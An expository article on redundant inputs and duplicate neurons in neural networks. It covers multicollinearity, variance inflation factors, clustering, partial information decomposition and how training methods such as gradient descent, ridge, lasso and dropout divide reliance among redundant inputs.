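# Redundant inputs and duplicate neurons in neural networks, and how to tell which inputs drive a prediction

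## What it means for inputs or neurons to be redundant

Inputs or neurons in a neural network are redundant when they carry the same information, so that one can replace another with little or no loss of accuracy. Inputs are redundant, for instance, when two columns of a dataset record nearly the same fact, and neurons are redundant when several of them respond alike to every example. Redundancy rarely makes predictions worse, but it makes them harder to explain, because if either of two inputs could have produced an output, the output alone does not show which one did.

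An *input* is one variable that the network receives, such as a column of a table, a pixel or a token (a word or piece of a word). A *neuron* computes a weighted sum of its incoming values, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The multipliers in the sum are the *weights*, and the neuron's output for a given example is its *activation*. Training adjusts the weights to lower the *training loss*, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers, or labels, on a set of examples. *Correlation*, a number between −1 and 1, measures how closely two variables follow a straight line when plotted against each other. An *attribution* is a number that an explanation method assigns to an input as its share in a prediction or in the model's overall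 behaviour.

*Redundant inputs* are inputs that carry overlapping information about the label, so that one can replace another with little loss of accuracy.

### Two copies of one input

In the simplest case, two inputs, x1 and x2, are exact copies of each other, and the label equals their shared value. Take the model a·x1 + b·x2, a network with only two weights. Since x1 and x2 agree in every row, the output is (a + b)·x1 and the error is (a + b − 1)·x1. The training loss depends only on the sum a + b, so it is zero for the weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2). More rows of the same kind do not determine the individual weights, because each row repeats the same constraint on the sum.

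These models are nevertheless different functions. The difference appears at an *off-data input*, a combination of input values that does not occur in the data:

| Weights (a, b) | Output at x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | Output at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 | Output at x1 = 0, x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (3, −2) | 1 | 3 | −2 |

This ambiguity in the weights also affects attributions. For a linear model, a simple attribution is the weight times the difference between the input and its mean. If both inputs average zero and an example has x1 = x2 = 2, the weights (1, 0) give attributions of 2 and 0, the weights (0, 1) give 0 and 2, and the weights (0.5, 0.5) give 1 and 1. In all three cases, the attributions sum to 2 and the prediction is 2.

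Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, use the same construction to separate two senses in which an input can be irrelevant. In the model with equal weights, x1 is statistically irrelevant once x2 is known, because it adds no information about the label. But x1 is still relevant to the function, because the model outputs 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (2, 0), which differ only in x1. With weights (0, 1), x1 is irrelevant in both senses, even though the data are the same.

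A single row with x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and label 1 would determine both weights, since it forces a = 1 and so b = 0. Without such a row, the split between a and b depends on something other than the data, such as the starting weights or the training algorithm. In decision trees, a tie-breaking rule can decide which copy is used. Raskutti and colleagues point out that different trees in a randomised ensemble may split on different copies, so that both copies get positive importance.

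Real inputs are seldom exact copies, and correlation between pairs is only a rough guide to redundancy. A table of income, expenses and savings may have no two similar columns, yet any one column can be computed from the other two. Two thermometers with independent errors may correlate strongly without being fully redundant, because averaging their readings reduces the noise by a factor of √2. Inputs can also be redundant when their correlation is zero. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, x1 is evenly spread between −1 and 1, x2 = x1², and the label equals x2. The correlation is zero because the positive and negative halves cancel, but x1 determines x2 completely. A flexible network could drop x2 and compute the square itself, while a linear model would lose accuracy without x2. Whether an input is redundant therefore depends partly on what the model can compute from the others.

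### The origin in regression

Statisticians knew this problem as *multicollinearity* long before neural networks. It means strong linear dependence among the inputs of a regression, which leaves predictions good but individual coefficients poorly determined. The least-squares equations have infinitely many solutions when inputs are exact copies, as above, and one unstable solution when they are near copies.

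Suppose that x1 and x2 each have mean zero and variance one, and a correlation of 0.99. The model can be rewritten as (a + b) times the average of the two inputs plus (a − b) times half their difference. The average varies a good deal from row to row, so the data pin down a + b. The difference hardly varies, so they say little about a − b. In the language of linear algebra, the correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 1.99, for the direction in which the inputs move together, and one of 0.01, for the direction in which they come apart. The variance of a fitted weight along each direction is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, which makes the difference 199 times as variable as the sum. (Variance inflation factors measure this effect for each input.)

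With 100 rows, label noise of standard deviation 0.5 and true weights of 0.5 each, the standard error of a + b is about 0.05 and that of a − b is about 0.71. An ordinary sample could easily produce weights of 0.85 and 0.15. A less lucky one could produce 1.2 and −0.2, which makes x2 appear to lower the outcome even though the outcome tends to rise with x2. These errors barely change the predictions because x1 and x2 are seldom far apart. An error of 0.71 in a − b shifts a typical prediction by 0.05, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation.

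Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, examined the same mechanism in physics data. One dataset describes 21,263 superconducting materials by 81 inputs, most of them closely related summaries (mean, weighted mean, geometric mean and so on) of eight elemental properties. Another describes 40,000 particles in a simulated glass-forming liquid by 60 inputs, which are six local quantities averaged at each of ten length scales. The fitted weights fluctuated from one sample of the data to the next, and physically similar inputs received large weights of opposite sign. Sharma and colleagues argue that multicollinearity can produce these opposing weights even where predictions generalise well, although they are often read as a symptom of overfitting.

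They also tested ridge regression, which adds a penalty on squared weights. The penalty suppresses the unstable directions but does not remove the arbitrariness, because the pattern of weights can change noticeably with the strength of the penalty while accuracy stays almost the same. Linear regression is the model people usually recommend when they find a neural network too opaque. If its weights are hard to interpret under multicollinearity, the difficulty does not come from depth or nonlinearity, and using a simpler model does not by itself solve it.

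### Duplicate neurons

Duplicate neurons follow the same algebra as duplicate inputs. Suppose a network's output combines two neurons with activations h1 and h2 as c1·h1 + c2·h2. If h1 = h2 = h on every example, the output is (c1 + c2)·h, so only the sum of the outgoing weights matters. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse operation, which copies a neuron together with its incoming weights and divides its outgoing weight between the copies. Splitting an outgoing weight of 1 into 0.5 and 0.5 preserves the network's function, and so does splitting it into 0.9 and 0.1.

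In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) define a group of duplicates as two or more neurons with identical incoming weights and biases whose outgoing weights add up to those of the single neuron they replace. They treat rescaling as a separate symmetry. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so neurons whose activations are proportional but not identical can also be redundant.

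Trained networks don't always fit these definitions exactly. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021) found that in the last hidden layer of sufficiently wide image networks, neurons tend to split into groups that carry identical information and differ only by independent noise. The working definition of *duplicate neurons* is therefore looser and covers neurons whose activations over the data are the same up to scale and small noise. Redundant layers also don't always consist of copies. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found that many sufficiently large random subsets of a layer's neurons performed about as well as the whole layer. Because this redundancy is spread over the layer, looking for matching pairs may miss it.

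Two neurons that are duplicates over the data can still differ on other inputs. In the example of the two copied inputs, suppose one neuron reads only x1 and another reads only x2, each with an incoming weight of 1. Their activations agree on every row, so they are duplicates by the working definition, but their incoming weights differ. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, one is active and the other is inactive. Merging them would leave every output on the data unchanged but would change the function elsewhere. Merging two neurons with identical incoming weights and biases leaves the function unchanged at every input.

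Redundant inputs can give rise to duplicate neurons, but either can occur without the other. If a network's only hidden neuron adds the redundant inputs x1 and x2, there is no second neuron for it to duplicate. A network with only one input has no redundant inputs, but it can still have two identical neurons that receive that input.

The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two copied inputs define different functions that agree on the data, so an experimenter can tell them apart by feeding the model an input outside the data where the copies differ. But the 0.5/0.5 and 0.9/0.1 splits between exactly duplicated neurons define the same function everywhere, so an experimenter can only distinguish them by looking inside the network. Internal measurements may also mislead. Theiss and colleagues show small networks that compute exactly the same function while their internal patterns of similarity between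 examples are nearly uncorrelated.

### Four questions about an input

"Which inputs matter?" can mean at least four things, and redundancy pulls their answers apart.

*Which inputs carry information about the label?* The answer depends only on the data, not on any network. In the two-copies example, x1 and x2 each determine the label on their own, so once one is known, the other adds nothing. One analyst may therefore report that x1 is perfectly informative and another that it is useless, and both are right, because only the second assumes x2 is already known.

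Which inputs a trained network uses is a question about *reliance*, meaning how far the network's output changes when someone changes an input. Reliance depends mainly on the network's fixed weights and less on the data. With weights (1, 0), a unit change in x1 changes the output by one, and a change in x2 does nothing. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) measures a model's reliance on an input as its expected loss with that input scrambled, divided by its ordinary expected loss. A value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means that it makes no difference.

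It is easy to answer one of these questions with a method suited to the other. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model but included it when they applied two versions of a standard attribution method, the Shapley value. The marginal version, which fills in missing inputs without regard to the known ones, gave body mass index no credit. The conditional version, which fills them in from their distribution given the known ones, gave it credit because it correlates with inputs the model uses. That credit is wrong as a description of the model but defensible as a description of where information about mortality lies. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between the versions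 depends on the application.

Another training run may use different inputs. The models (1, 0) and (0, 1) both belong to the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit a task about equally well, and nothing in the data prevents a second run from producing the other one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model in which income and debt-to-income ratio can trade places as the top-ranked input when only the random seed changes. A lender can therefore learn little about the next model from a true statement about this one. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of importance an input can have: to a fitted model, to a learning algorithm, and in the process that generated the data. Measuring the second usually requires refitting on resampled data.

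*Which inputs cause the outcome in the world?* None of the other three answers settles this, and Burk and colleagues state that importance does not imply a causal effect. The two-copies data could come from a chain in which x1 sets x2 and x2 sets the outcome, which is one of Raskutti and colleagues' examples. Intervening on either input would then change the outcome, even though x1 adds no information about the outcome once x2 is known. The same data could also arise if x1 set the outcome directly and x2 were only a by-product of x1. Randomly assigning x2 would distinguish the two cases, but collecting more observational data would not. A network with weights (0, 1) relies entirely on x2 in both cases, but in the second, raising x2 by hand would raise the prediction without changing the outcome.

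## How to find redundant inputs and decide whether to keep them

An analyst can look for redundant inputs before training a network, because redundancy is a property of the data. The usual procedure starts with the quickest check, the correlation between each pair of inputs. The analyst then predicts each input from all the others, first with a linear model and then with a nonlinear one, and finally sorts the inputs into groups.

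### From pairwise correlations to nonlinear prediction

A table of pairwise correlations reveals near copies but can miss an input that is the sum of others, such as income when the other inputs are expenses and savings. *Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors* (Gregorich, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a blood test that reports a total white cell count along with the counts of the five cell types that make it up. If x3 = x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and have equal variance, x3 has a correlation of only 0.71 with each of them. A sum of ten such inputs has a correlation of 0.32 with each one, which few analysts would investigate.

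The *variance inflation factor* (VIF) detects an input that is a sum of other inputs. Computing it for one input involves regressing that input on all the others to find R², the share of its variance that the regression explains. The factor is 1/(1 − R²). In a linear regression, overlap with the other inputs multiplies the variance of the input's fitted weight by this factor. With only two inputs, R² is the squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 gives a factor of 5.3 and a correlation of 0.98 gives about 25. For an exact sum, R² is 1 and the factor is infinite.

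Analysts commonly treat a variance inflation factor above 10 as a problem, and some use a cut-off of 5 or 3. These cut-offs concern the stability of regression weights, so they have no special meaning for a neural network, where the factor is just another way to express R². A factor of 10 means that the other inputs explain 90% of an input's variance, and a factor of 5 means they explain 80%.

Removing every input above the cut-off at once is a mistake, because both members of a pair of copies have an infinite factor and both would be removed. *Fire susceptibility assessment in the Carpathians using an interpretable framework* describes a safer routine: remove the input with the highest factor, recalculate the rest, and repeat until all of them fall below the cut-off. The factor is also unreliable when there are few rows per input. With 100 rows and 50 unrelated random inputs, R² averages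 about 0.5 by chance, and with 100 inputs every regression fits perfectly, so every factor is infinite.

Linear regression can understate how redundant an input is when its relationship to the other inputs is curved. Gregorich and colleagues examined calendar year and annual carbon dioxide emissions from 1880 to 2014, which have a correlation of 0.93 and a variance inflation factor (VIF) of 7.1, equivalent to an R² of 0.86. When they predicted emissions from the year with a flexible curve, R² rose to 0.988, which would correspond to a VIF of 83. Their method, redundancy analysis, predicts each input from a sum of smooth curves, one for each of the other inputs.

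Adding a separate curve for each input still misses redundancy that appears only when inputs are combined. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and x3 is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match (their exclusive-or). Every pairwise correlation is zero and every VIF is 1. The curves fail too, because x3 is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of either flip alone. A model that can use both flips together, such as a random forest or a small network, can predict x3 perfectly. The analyst should score such a model on rows held out of training, because a flexible model can memorise noise and make unrelated inputs look redundant.

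| Relation between the inputs | Highest pairwise correlation | Highest VIF | R² from added curves | R² from a model with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near copies, correlation 0.98 | 0.98 | 25 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| x3 = x1 + x2 | 0.71 | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| x2 = x1², x1 evenly spread around zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x3 = exclusive-or of x1 and x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each input should be used as the target in turn. In the third row, x2 is redundant but x1 is not, because x2 gives no information about the sign of x1.

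### Sorting inputs into groups

With dozens of inputs, hierarchical clustering shows which ones overlap with each other, unlike a list of R² values. It starts with each input in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, where closeness usually means high correlation, positive or negative. The merges form a tree called a dendrogram, and cutting it at a chosen height gives the final groups.

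scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a tutorial for a widely used Python library, applies this method to 30 measurements of breast tumours. It uses one minus the absolute rank correlation as the distance, picks the cut by eye and keeps one input from each group. A random forest had a test accuracy of 0.97 both before and after the reduction. The test set contains only 143 tumours, so a single case is worth 0.7 percentage points and a small loss would be hard to detect.

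The groups depend on the merging rule as well as the cut. *Single linkage* measures the distance between two groups by their closest members, so chains can form. If A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, all three join at the same height even though A and C may have a correlation as low as 0.28. *Complete linkage* uses the farthest members and would keep A and C apart until a much greater height if their correlation were that low.

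Clustering by pairwise correlation also misses any redundancy that those correlations miss. The three exclusive-or bits, for example, are as far apart as inputs can be. To detect inputs that are sums of others, *Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables* (2013) measures the closeness of two groups by their canonical correlation, the highest correlation obtainable between a weighted sum of one group and a weighted sum of the other. When x3 = x1 + x2, the first merge joins x3 to x1 or x2 at a correlation of 0.71. The remaining input then has a canonical correlation of 1 with that pair, so all three end up in the same cluster.

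### Redundancy among inputs and redundancy about the label

None of these checks uses the label. If some inputs completely determine another input, that input adds no information about any label once the others are known. Partial overlap does not guarantee this, because the label may depend on the part that does not overlap.

Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, simulated a case of this kind with two classes. The mean of x1 is −0.5 in one class and 0.5 in the other, with a variance of 0.1. The distribution of x2 is the same in both classes, so x2 alone cannot distinguish them. Within each class, the two inputs have a correlation of 0.89. The best possible classifier makes errors on about 5.7% of cases with x1 alone and on about 0.02% with both inputs, because it can use x2 to estimate and subtract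 most of the noise in x1. Dropping x2 because of its high correlation with x1 would lose this gain.

Two inputs can also be redundant when they are only weakly correlated. Suppose y, A and B are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. Let y be the label, and let the inputs be x1 = y + 2A and x2 = y + 2B. The correlation between x1 and x2 is only 0.2, but each is odd exactly when y is 1, so either one determines the label and the other adds no information about it.

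The Python library SHAP, which computes Shapley values, includes a clustering function that directly measures how redundant two inputs are for predicting the label. According to SHAP's *bar plot* page, the function trains boosted-tree models to predict the label from pairs of inputs, compares their losses, and scores each pair from 0 (fully redundant) to 1 (independent). In a census dataset on income, the only pair more than 50% redundant was relationship and marital status. Computation time grows with the number of pairs, which is 435 for 30 inputs, and comparing pairs again misses redundancy that involves three or more inputs.

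### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

*Partial information decomposition*, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information that inputs carry about a label into separate parts. It builds on *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. For two inputs, x1 and x2, the parts are redundant information, which either input supplies alone; information unique to x1; information unique to x2; and synergistic information, which only the two together supply. In the examples below, each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the inputs are independent except in the first row.

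| Label | Redundant | Unique to x1 | Unique to x2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals x1, and x2 is a copy of x1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equals x1, and x2 is unrelated | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or of x1 and x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 only if both inputs are 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the two inputs are independent but carry redundant information about the label, because a 0 in either one is enough to determine that the label is 0.

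Ordinary mutual information cannot separate the four parts because it gives only three equations for four unknowns. The information in x1 alone is its unique part plus the redundant part, and likewise for x2, while the information in both together is the sum of all four. Conditional mutual information, which measures what x1 adds once x2 is known, equals the unique part of x1 plus the synergy. If x1 is equally informative with and without x2, the inputs may be unrelated, or redundancy and synergy may be cancelling out.

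A fourth equation has to come from a definition, and researchers disagree about which definition to use. Suppose the inputs x1 and x2 are independent fair bits and the label records both. Williams and Beer's original measure counts one bit as redundant because the inputs supply the same amount of information, even though the information is different. The later measure that Wollstadt and colleagues use counts no redundant bits and one unique bit for each input.

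The number of parts grows quickly with the number of inputs. Wollstadt and colleagues give 18 parts for three inputs, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. More inputs also require more data. Sorting each of ten inputs into five bins creates almost ten million combinations, most of which will be empty in any ordinary dataset. There is also an impossibility proof for the standard scheme in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026), which uses three bits, the third being the exclusive-or of the other two.

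With many inputs, the practical alternative is to compare one candidate at a time with the set already chosen. Wollstadt and colleagues start with an empty set and add the input with the highest conditional mutual information. They stop when no remaining input adds more than shuffled data would, and then remove any chosen input that is no longer needed. On a simulated problem with seven true drivers and two redundant inputs, this method found 99.6% of the drivers, while ranking inputs by ordinary mutual information found 54.7%. On another benchmark, where the information was almost entirely synergistic, it found only 3.5%. With an exclusive-or, for example, neither bit is informative alone, so the search stops before choosing anything.

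### Groups in images and text

A table column means the same thing in every row, but a pixel position may show an ear in one photograph and sky in the next, so correlations between positions across a dataset are of little use for understanding a particular image unless the images are aligned, as scans of centred digits are. The meaning of the fifth token in a sentence varies in the same way. Groups in images and text therefore usually come from the individual example, as patches or regions of similar colour in an image, and words, phrases or sentences in text. SHAP's *Partition explainer* page recommends giving credit to these contiguous chunks, but warns that sharing credit within a cluster can be undesirable for tabular data.

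Whether inputs are next to each other is only a rough guide to whether they are redundant. A film review may contain "superb" in its first sentence and "a triumph" in its last, and either may be enough to predict a positive rating. Grouping inputs by sentence would put these redundant inputs in separate groups.

### Keep, combine or drop

An analyst who finds redundant inputs can keep them all, combine them or drop some. Gregorich and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the model's purpose, because the checks for redundancy can be misleading. In data on 176 COVID-19 patients, two measures of lung damage had a correlation of 0.76. No check indicated that either should be removed, but adding the second to the first did not improve predictions of severe disease. In the emissions example, the checks indicated that an input should be removed, but the model needed the calendar year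 to serve its purpose, which was to separate the effect of emissions on temperature from a long-term trend.

Keeping every input makes sense when the aim is prediction and there are plenty of rows, or when the inputs have independent errors that average out. It can also help when an input fails. Suppose two sensors report the same signal, with mean zero and variance one, and one of them fails and sends a constant zero. A model with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 then has a typical error of 0.5, while a model that reads only the failed sensor always outputs zero and has a typical error of 1. A model trained on both columns could still end up with weights of (1, 0) and lack this protection, but the second reading would be available for a backup model.

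Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, observed a similar benefit among neurons in small networks. When they switched off random neurons during training, redundancy in the hidden layers increased and the networks lost less performance when neurons were later removed. On a task that only required copying an input, performance stayed high until more than half of the neurons were removed. Networks that computed an exclusive-or remained fragile, because synergistic information is lost when any one of its sources is removed.

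Keeping redundant inputs makes explanations of the model's predictions ambiguous. If this ambiguity is the only problem, the analyst can leave the model unchanged and attribute importance to the redundant inputs as a group.

Combining inputs is justified when they measure the same underlying quantity and the differences between them are noise or of no interest. *Quantified Sleep* (2021), a study of one person's sleep data, found that hourly movement readings between 1 and 7 a.m. were so highly correlated that their mean captured most of the linear information. When inputs have no natural average, analysts often use the first *principal component*, the weighted sum that retains the most variance. For two standardised inputs with a correlation of 0.98, it retains 99% of the variance.

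The variance it discards may still be what matters for the label. If the label is 1 whenever x1 exceeds x2, it depends only on their difference, and the average of the two inputs may be no help in predicting it. Re-expressing the inputs avoids this loss. In the blood data, neutrophils (one of the five cell types) and the total white cell count have a correlation of 0.982 and a VIF of 28. Gregorich and colleagues replaced the total with the total minus neutrophils, which lowered the VIF to 1.8 without discarding any information.

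Dropping an input is the simplest choice, but the result is the easiest to misread. Suppose that x2 causes the outcome with a weight of 1, and x1 has no effect but has a correlation of 0.98 with x2. Both have a variance of 1. If the analyst drops x2 and refits a linear model, x1 receives a weight of 0.98 and explains 96% of the variance that x2 explained. The accuracy barely changes, but x1 now appears to be the single strong input, even though x2 causes the outcome.

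Studies routinely take this risk. *Investigating associations between COVID-19 mortality and population-level health and socioeconomic indicators* kept the prevalence of kidney disease in its model but removed the prevalence of diabetes, heart disease and high blood pressure because each was highly correlated with it. Any importance attributed to kidney disease in that model may be partly or wholly due to the other three conditions.

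Dropped inputs may also be needed later to correct a misleading result. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated customers deciding whether to renew a subscription. Advertising spend had no effect on renewal, but it ranked among the top three of eight inputs because it reflected monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade, which did affect renewal. They then used the other inputs to predict advertising spend and renewal separately, tested whether the prediction errors were related, and found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). They could not have made this correction if they had dropped usage and upgrade time as redundant.

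Dropping an input is easiest to justify when it is an exact copy of another input, or when the model can calculate it from the others, and no one needs it as a backup. If two inputs only partly overlap, dropping one needs a reason beyond their correlation, such as the cost of measuring it or firm knowledge that it is a by-product of the other. *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study* favors clinical understanding over the highest VIF for choosing which input to drop.

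Analysts can also test the rejected inputs by training a model on them alone. Lötsch, Himmelspach and Kringel (2026), in *Resolving Interpretation Challenges in Machine Learning Feature Selection With an Iterative Approach*, did this for models that predict sex from pain measurements of 125 volunteers, after adding a noisy copy of the best predictor. The lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero, selected four inputs, including the original but not the copy. Logistic regression had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for men and women) of 0.742 on the four selected inputs and 0.708 on the eight rejected ones, where guessing gives 0.5. With only 25 people in the validation set, this gap is too small to show which set is better, but the rejected inputs clearly contain information about sex. When rejected inputs predict this well, the analyst should report each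 selected input together with the rejected inputs it stands in for.

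## Which of several redundant inputs a network learns to use

How much a network learns to rely on each of several redundant inputs depends on the starting weights, the training method, the scale of each input and how complicated a function the network needs to extract the information from that input. In small models, this split can be calculated with a few lines of algebra, but in larger networks it has to be measured by experiment.

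### Gradient descent in a linear model

*Gradient descent*, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight (its *gradient*). In the earlier model a·x1 + b·x2, x1 and x2 are exact copies and the label equals their shared value. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error times x1 for a and the error times x2 for b. Since x1 and x2 are equal, the gradients are too, so every step changes a and b by the same amount and a − b never changes.

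The starting weights therefore determine the final ones. Training stops when a + b = 1. Weights that start at (0, 0) end at (0.5, 0.5). If they start at (0.3, −0.1), their sum has to rise by 0.8, so each weight gains 0.4 and they end at (0.7, 0.3).

When two inputs differ only in scale, gradient descent makes the network rely more on the larger one. If x2 = 2·x1, the gradient for b is twice the gradient for a, so b moves twice as far. The output is (a + 2b)·x1, and weights that start at zero end at a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, so x1 supplies 20% of the output and x2 supplies 80%. In general, an input k times as large as its copy supplies k²/(1 + k²) of the output. If a network received the same length in both centimetres and metres, the centimetre input would supply 99.99% of the output. Standardising both inputs to the same variance restores the even split. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent,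 divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. With Adam, a and b therefore take equal steps and both end at 1/3, so x2 supplies 67% of the output.

Near copies follow the same path for a long time. Suppose x1 and x2 have variance one and a correlation of 0.99, and the label equals x1, so the correct weights (a, b) are (1, 0). The error in a + b shrinks 199 times as fast as the error in a − b, the same ratio that made the difference unstable in regression. With a learning rate (the multiplier on each step) of 0.1 and both weights starting at zero, 50 steps remove more than 99% of the loss and bring the weights to about (0.52, 0.48). Reaching (0.75, 0.25) takes about 700 steps. If training stops early, the model can therefore rely almost equally on both inputs even though only one determines the label.

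### Penalties, noise and dropout

Ridge regression divides the output between redundant inputs in the same proportions as gradient descent from zero. Among all weights with a + b = 1, the pair (0.5, 0.5) has the smallest sum of squares, 0.5, compared with 1 for (1, 0). If x2 = 2·x1, the constraint becomes a + 2b = 1 and (0.2, 0.4) has the smallest sum, which again gives x2 80% of the output. Ridge also removes the influence of the starting weights, because the penalty keeps shrinking a − b and, when the inputs are exact copies, the error gradient does not restore it.

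When inputs are exact copies, an L1 penalty, the one used in the lasso, does not determine how the weight is split between them. For two copies with weights a and b, the penalty is proportional to |a| + |b|, which equals 1 for (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), so every split without negative weights is equally good. The common claim that L1 always picks one of several redundant inputs and drops the rest is therefore wrong for exact copies. The split depends on the algorithm that fits the weights. Coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time, gives all the weight to whichever column it updates first. A method that starts both weights at zero and updates them together keeps them equal.

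The claim holds when the scales differ. If x2 = 2·x1, the penalty is 1 for fitting the label with x1 alone and 0.5 with x2 alone, so the lasso uses only x2. It would do the same if the scale of x2 were only 1% larger than that of x1.

When inputs are near copies, sampling noise usually determines which one is selected. In the earlier example, two inputs with a correlation of 0.99 received least-squares weights of 1.2 and −0.2 in an unlucky sample. Adding a lasso penalty of just 0.002·(|a| + |b|) to half the mean squared error brings the second weight to zero. The lasso then selects only the first input, but it could have selected the other in a different sample.

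Adding random noise to the inputs during training makes a model spread its reliance across redundant inputs. If two inputs receive independent noise of variance s², the model multiplies that noise by their weights, a and b, which adds s²(a² + b²) to the expected squared error. This term is the ridge penalty, so exact copies get equal weights. Equal weights reduce this added error because the two noises partly cancel.

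*Input dropout* sets inputs to zero at random during training and scales up the ones that remain, which keeps each input's average unchanged. Suppose it drops each of two copies half the time, and the copies have variance one. The best model that uses one input has a weight of 0.5 and an expected squared error of 0.5, while the best model that uses both has a weight of 1/3 on each and an error of 0.33. Dropout penalises each input's squared contribution to the output rather than its squared weight, so the scale of the inputs makes no difference, and each supplies half of the output even if x2 = 2·x1.

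### What depth changes

The equal-gradient argument also applies to the first layer of a deep network. If a neuron receives two exact copies of an input, its weights for them get equal gradients whatever the later layers do, so the difference between those weights stays at its starting value. Depth matters more when each input reaches the output along its own path, as when one filter in an image network responds to wheels and another to headlights.

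The simplest model of separate paths writes each weight as a square, a = u² and b = v², and trains u and v. The square stands in for two layers, whose weights multiply along a path. By the chain rule, the gradient for u is 2u times the gradient for a, so a path with a larger weight grows faster. If the two inputs are exact copies, a and b grow at the same percentage rate, so training preserves the ratio between their random starting weights. Starting weights of 0.02 and 0.01 end at 0.67 and 0.33. In the plain linear model, training preserves the difference instead, and the same starting weights end at 0.505 and 0.495.

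If x2 = 2·x1, the weight on x2 grows at twice the percentage rate of the weight on x1. When both weights start at 0.01, the weight on x1 grows 6.8-fold, to 0.068. The weight on x2 grows by the square of that factor, about 47-fold, to 0.466, so x2 supplies 93% of the output. If both weights start at 0.0001 instead, x2's share rises to 99.3%.

Weight decay, the usual name for a ridge penalty in a network, also acts differently in this model. A penalty on u² + v² is a penalty on a + b, which is the L1 penalty. It is therefore the same for any split between exact copies, and when the copies differ in scale, it favours the input with the larger scale.

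| Training method | Split between exact copies | Share of x2 when x2 = 2·x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | Even | 80% |
| Adam from zero | Even | 67% |
| Ridge penalty, or equal noise on both inputs | Even | 80% |
| L1 penalty | Any split without negative weights | 100% |
| Input dropout | Even | 50% |
| Squared weights, both starting at 0.01 | Even, because the starting weights are equal | 93% |

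### Equally easy views and the random seed

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) presents a theory of how image networks choose among several sufficient cues, called *views*. A car, for instance, is recognisable by its headlights, wheels or windows. The simplest case has two classes with two views each. In 80% of a class's examples, both of its views are present at full strength. Another 10% contain only the first view, and the last 10% only the second. Every example also contains one of the other class's views at a tenth of full strength.

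A network trained on such data first learns one view for each class, which lets it classify the 90% of training examples that contain that view. Once the network classifies them confidently, these examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10%, which contain only the other view, are too few for the network to learn that view from, so it memorises them by their noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training examples and 90% on new ones.

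The random seed, which sets the starting weights, determines which view the network learns. In Allen-Zhu and Li's network, the activation function follows a fourth power near zero, so the response z to a view grows at a rate proportional to z³. This amplifies a small lead, whereas squared weights only preserve it. If two responses start at 0.011 and 0.010 and grow this way, the second has reached only 0.024 when the first reaches 1. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a general version of this result for many classes. If a small fraction μ of examples show only one view, a single network misclassifies about μ/2 of new examples. The average of several networks with different seeds misclassifies less than μ/100, because together the networks have learned all the views.

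The researchers tested the theory by training ResNet-34, a common 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Ten networks that differed only in their random seeds had an average accuracy of 71.7%, and averaging their outputs raised it to 76.9%. Training the sum of ten networks as one large model gave an accuracy of only 68.9%, so the gain did not come from size. According to the theory, this is because jointly trained networks stop learning from an example once their sum classifies it correctly, while separately trained networks each have to find a view of their own.

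Another experiment fed new networks only some of the channels (each the set of activations from one filter) of a trained network's intermediate layer. In one setting, using 8 channels instead of 64 lowered the accuracy of single networks from 76.1% to 69.2%, but lowered the accuracy of their averaged predictions only from 79.6% to 78.2%. Much of the information about the class was evidently available from different subsets of channels.

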